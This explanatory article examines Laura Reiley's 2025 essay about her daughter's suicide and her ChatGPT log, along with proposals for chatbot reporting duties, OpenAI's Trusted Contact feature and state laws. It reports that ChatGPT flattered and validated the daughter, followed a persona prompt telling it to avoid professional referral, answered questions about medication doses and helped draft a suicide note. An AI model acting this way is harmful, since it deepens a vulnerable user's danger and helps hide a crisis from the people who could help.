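By mid-2024 Reiley was a science writer at Cornell University. She had probably left the Post by then, some time after it published the climate story in 2023. Her Ambrook biography gives neither a date nor a reason for the move.

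## The 2025 essay on ChatGPT and her case for regulating chatbots

The death of her only child led Reiley to write about AI. Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29, during a short illness with mood and hormone symptoms that her doctors were still trying to diagnose. Her family searched her journals and voice memos for an explanation. In July, Rottenberg's best friend checked her history on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and found months of conversations with "Harry", a therapist persona that Rottenberg had ChatGPT adopt using a prompt shared on Reddit.

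Reiley, by then a science writer at Cornell, began reporting on how the technology might have failed her daughter, and found that courts and state legislatures were already considering similar questions. In August 2025, The New York Times published her essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*. In a note under the essay, the newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over the company's use of copyrighted work.

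Reiley shared the log with NPR for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that it runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Much of it is ordinary, such as Rottenberg's requests for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. She also asked which medications to take and at what doses, and the chatbot's willingness to answer put Reiley into a "blind rage" when she first read it. The Times of London's *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025) reports that the messages carry no dates, which probably explains why the essay dates a crucial one only to "around early November".

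### What the essay argues

Reiley gives the chatbot some credit. When her daughter wrote about suicidal thoughts, Harry told her to seek professional help, list emergency contacts and limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself. It also suggested a safety plan, a written list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts that a clinician and a patient at risk of suicide prepare together. According to NPR, Harry also recommended the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the United States can call or text at any hour.

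Replies quoted in the essay and by NPR show that ChatGPT sometimes referred Rottenberg to professionals. Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine* (2025), however, reported that the prompt had told ChatGPT not to do so and that it appeared to have followed that instruction.

In the November message, Rottenberg told Harry that she planned to kill herself within weeks. Harry urged her to contact someone right away. Rottenberg also wrote that she had not told anyone, including her therapist, about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to.

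Reiley argues that a therapist who heard this would have done more. Clinicians usually interrupt the session after such a statement to go through a checklist and make a safety plan. A well-trained therapist would have challenged her daughter's self-defeating thoughts, and could have broken confidentiality, encouraged hospital treatment or had her committed. Reiley adds that no one can know whether that would have saved her daughter.

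Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, read the log for NPR and mostly agreed. She thought the chatbot had answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind, and that it should have explored why Rottenberg said she didn't want to tell her therapist. Whiteside knew Rottenberg had died by suicide when she read the log, which makes missed chances easier to see, but she ordinarily asks suicidal people about their suicidal thoughts first.

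Reiley then turns to agreeability, her term for a chatbot's tendency to please and validate the user, which researchers call sycophancy. She writes that "Harry didn't kill Sophie," but that AI catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst and so helped her build a "black box" around her distress.

Reiley told The Times of London that she and her husband had asked their daughter that winter to list things she would do for herself each day. They took her thoughtful list as a sign that she was thinking clearly, but later learned from the log that ChatGPT had generated it. This is good evidence that the chatbot helped hide the crisis, but flattery had little to do with it. The list was a routine writing task, and a less sycophantic chatbot would probably have produced the same one.

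Accounts of the note Rottenberg left also differ. According to the essay, she asked Harry to improve it. NPR reports that the chatbot first refused to write it, then did. In *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Reiley said companies could simply program chatbots to decline such requests. If NPR is right, ChatGPT already had some safeguard of this kind, but it was unreliable.

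Reiley frames her two main proposals as questions. She asks whether Harry should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened, and whether a chatbot could make a user complete a safety plan before it gives any more advice. She leaves the answers to "smarter minds than mine".

### Would people confide in a chatbot that could report them?

The first proposal borrows from mandatory reporting, a professional's duty to break confidentiality and alert others when someone is in serious danger. Reiley has sometimes overstated this duty. In a 2026 podcast interview, Hepburn's *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, she said therapists must alert the authorities when a patient has a definite plan. The rules vary by state, and many states allow but do not require a therapist to break confidentiality for a suicidal adult.

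Reiley also provides much of the argument against her own proposal. In the essay, she suggests that her daughter may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared being committed, and that talking to a chatbot "had fewer consequences". If Harry had been able to report her, she might have hidden those thoughts from it too. Reiley told Hepburn that many people use chatbots because the bots lack "the power to rat them out", and called privacy the main obstacle to bringing in human help.

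Research on therapy patients supports her suspicion. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a 2026 paper on suicide care, cites a study in which 70 percent of clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a 2026 analysis of TikTok posts, avoiding the hospital was the most prominent reason for keeping quiet, and some people regretted being honest with a clinician.

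In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About a fifth said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. Sixty-two percent didn't want to burden or worry another person, which resembles Reiley's account of her daughter trying to shield her family.

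The participants also ranked six possible chatbot replies to a statement of suicidal intent. They disagreed about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last. The researchers compared the average ranks of three replies that offered crisis resources or a human with those of three that kept the user talking to the chatbot. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year favored resources or a human by 1.30 places. The margin was 0.54 among people who had such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk.

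So the people an alert is meant to protect seem to want one least. The question was hypothetical, and everyone in the sample had already chosen to confide in a chatbot. But talking to a counselor is a milder step than a call to a relative or the police, so resistance to Reiley's proposal could be greater than these figures suggest.

Losing those disclosures matters partly because there is some evidence that telling a chatbot helps people. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. The data are several years old and self-reported. In the 2026 survey, 107 people rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as very important, and 61 percent of them said AI often helped with it. Neither figure proves that chatbots prevent suicides,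 but both are reasons not to drive users away.

Reporting would also produce errors on a large scale. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* points out that AI systems and the moderators who check their warnings are not clinicians, and that a platform may have hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist has dozens of patients. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If its system wrongly flagged one in a thousand each week, it would raise 800,000 false alarms a week. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson also objects on privacy grounds that detecting risk requires companies to analyze conversations and infer facts about users' mental health, which some state laws restrict.

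The best reply, from the legal publication Lawfare, is that people expect less confidentiality from software than from a therapist, so a duty to warn or protect should be easier to justify for an AI company. The model for this duty is the Tarasoff case, in which California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a client seriously threatens.

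That reply works better for violence than for suicide. A threatened victim has a claim to protection whatever the user wants, but when a user is suicidal, the person at risk is the user. Rottenberg was an adult and had asked for confidentiality. Even if users have little legal right to privacy, they may stop talking to a chatbot once they learn that it can report them.

KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) argues that a clinician's decision to report is part of a wider set of obligations, including privacy, informed consent and acting in the patient's interest, none of which binds a chatbot. A law that applied only the reporting duty to chatbots would expose users to the consequences of disclosure without the protections that therapists' patients have.

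Reiley's more recent version of the proposal is narrower and easier to defend. She told Hepburn she hoped for a "secondary mode" that starts when a user states a clear plan, which she distinguished from a wish to be dead. Hanson reports that language models handle explicit statements of intent much better than vague ones, so a rule limited to explicit plans should cause fewer errors. It would also have covered the November message. But users who knew the rule could still avoid it by not mentioning their plan.

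It is hard to say what an alert would have changed for Reiley's family. Rottenberg told her parents in December 2024, two months before she died, that she was suicidal, so NPR's headline that she told no one but ChatGPT is too strong. With an alert in November, they would have learned this about a month earlier, and also learned that she had a plan. But when they did find out, she persuaded them that the danger had passed, even though her father is a psychologist who studies depression.

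The compulsory safety plan has different weaknesses. Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, note that safety planning is associated with less suicidal behavior and more engagement with treatment, though the evidence on deaths is limited. But this research concerns plans that patients make with someone else. *When the clinician becomes the manager* warns that a patient can complete a plan and appear cooperative while hiding an intention to die. A user who has to fill in a form to continue a chat has an even stronger reason to give whatever answers will get them past the form. The user could also have a chatbot write the plan, as Rottenberg did with her daily list.

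### From "can't know" to "might be alive today"

Soon after the essay, Reiley told The Times of London that she did not intend to sue OpenAI. "I am not blaming AI for her death," she said, but she argued that if millions of vulnerable people were using something that could harm them, it was a faulty consumer product. She expected AI to do more good than harm. She was also hopeful about its use in therapy, and told RNZ that the mental health profession should help set the standards.

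That October she told Scripps News that chatbots lack the "beneficial friction" of a relationship with a human therapist. She also said "we won't and can't know" whether her daughter would have been more likely to confide in a person if she hadn't confided in ChatGPT.

By the summer of 2026, Reiley was willing to guess what would have happened without the chatbot. She told NPR that there would "likely" have been more spillover into her daughter's relationships with real people, "and she might be alive today". This goes further than the essay, which asked whether a better-designed Harry might have helped save her daughter, because it suggests that her daughter might have been safer with no Harry at all. Reiley still does not call the chatbot the cause of death, as Chatterjee (2026) makes clear in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, the broadcast version of NPR's report.

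Reiley's new view is a possible answer to the worry about lost disclosures. If chatbots replace conversations with people, driving users away from chatbots could lead some to talk to a friend or therapist instead. But Rottenberg had a therapist, a close friend and attentive parents, and she hid the extent of her distress from all of them. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 16.3 percent of their participants had no support except AI, and that 70 percent of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers could not tell whether AI had replaced other support or was used because there was none. Reiley can't tell either, so her earlier statement that she "can't know" fits the evidence better than her new view does.

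Her criticism of chatbots' agreeability has held up well. She told Hepburn that people who care about you push back when your thinking goes wrong, whereas a chatbot is an "affirmation machine". She also objects to chatbots talking as if they were people. ChatGPT called her daughter brave for telling it about her suicidal thoughts, which Reiley thought was backwards because her daughter was telling a machine to avoid telling a person. In the 2026 survey, 74 percent of participants had encountered sycophancy, and it was more strongly correlated with bad outcomes than any other chatbot behavior. On average, participants rated respectful pushback as more important than emotional warmth. These are correlations in self-reported data, but they suggest that many users want the pushback Reiley says is missing.

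### OpenAI's replies and Trusted Contact

OpenAI first replied in the essay itself, where a spokeswoman said the company was developing automated tools to detect and respond to users in distress. Weeks later, The Times of London reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was considering having ChatGPT alert the authorities when young people discussed suicide. In 2026 the company told NPR that the case was heartbreaking, that ChatGPT was no substitute for professional care, and that it had kept improving the chatbot's responses with advice from mental health experts.

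Hepburn saw some of the improvement in her own tests. When she first tested ChatGPT for her podcast, its voice mode offered no crisis resources until she asked, and then gave an outdated phone number, although the text version gave the right one. When she tried again after interviewing Reiley, she got a box with direct links to the lifeline. The experts Chatterjee interviewed thought general-purpose chatbots had become much safer since Rottenberg's death.

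OpenAI came closest to Reiley's reporting proposal on May 7, 2026, when it began to introduce Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works. A user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which they aim to do in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message, without details or transcripts of the chat, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user.

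This design addresses several objections to mandatory reporting because users consent in advance, a human checks for false alarms, and the alert goes to someone the user chose. The survey offers some indirect support for involving friends and family. Participants whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional help had no detectable link with contacting a professional.

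But the feature protects only people who turn it on. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, called it "kind of a small step in the right direction". She told NPR that users could get around it with a second account, and that a contact who didn't accept the invitation could add to a user's distress. She also said the feature puts the responsibility back on the user. She would rather have trained counselors from the crisis line join the conversation. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures. Rottenberg, who told Harry she didn't plan to tell anyone, seems unlikely to have signed up.

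### The laws she wants

Reiley thinks change has to come through legislation because AI companies won't voluntarily adopt measures that slow their growth. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a partial counterexample, although the company introduced it while facing lawsuits and new state laws. She told NPR that people in meetings often say a New York sandwich is more heavily regulated than a chatbot, a comparison she considers a little exaggerated but apt.

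In the interviews with NPR and Hepburn, Reiley endorses no law by name. She told Hepburn that barring everyone under 18 from chatbots was unrealistic and that lawmakers would have to work out protections case by case. Two US senators had proposed a ban for young users in October 2025.

State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Much of this legislation concerns children. California named its Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI eight days after Reiley's essay appeared, going by the dates in Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now*. In June 2026 lawmakers in New York, where Reiley lives, passed restrictions on chatbots that interact with minors, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in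 NY Bill* (2026). Neither measure was written for adults like Reiley's daughter, who was 29.

*AB 1988* (2026), a bill considered by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, deals with "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. It somewhat resembles Reiley's idea of stopping the conversation until the user has made a safety plan. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, that state's new rules protect people of all ages. They require a chatbot to refer users to a crisis service as soon as it detects suicidal thoughts, which ChatGPT had already done for Reiley's daughter.
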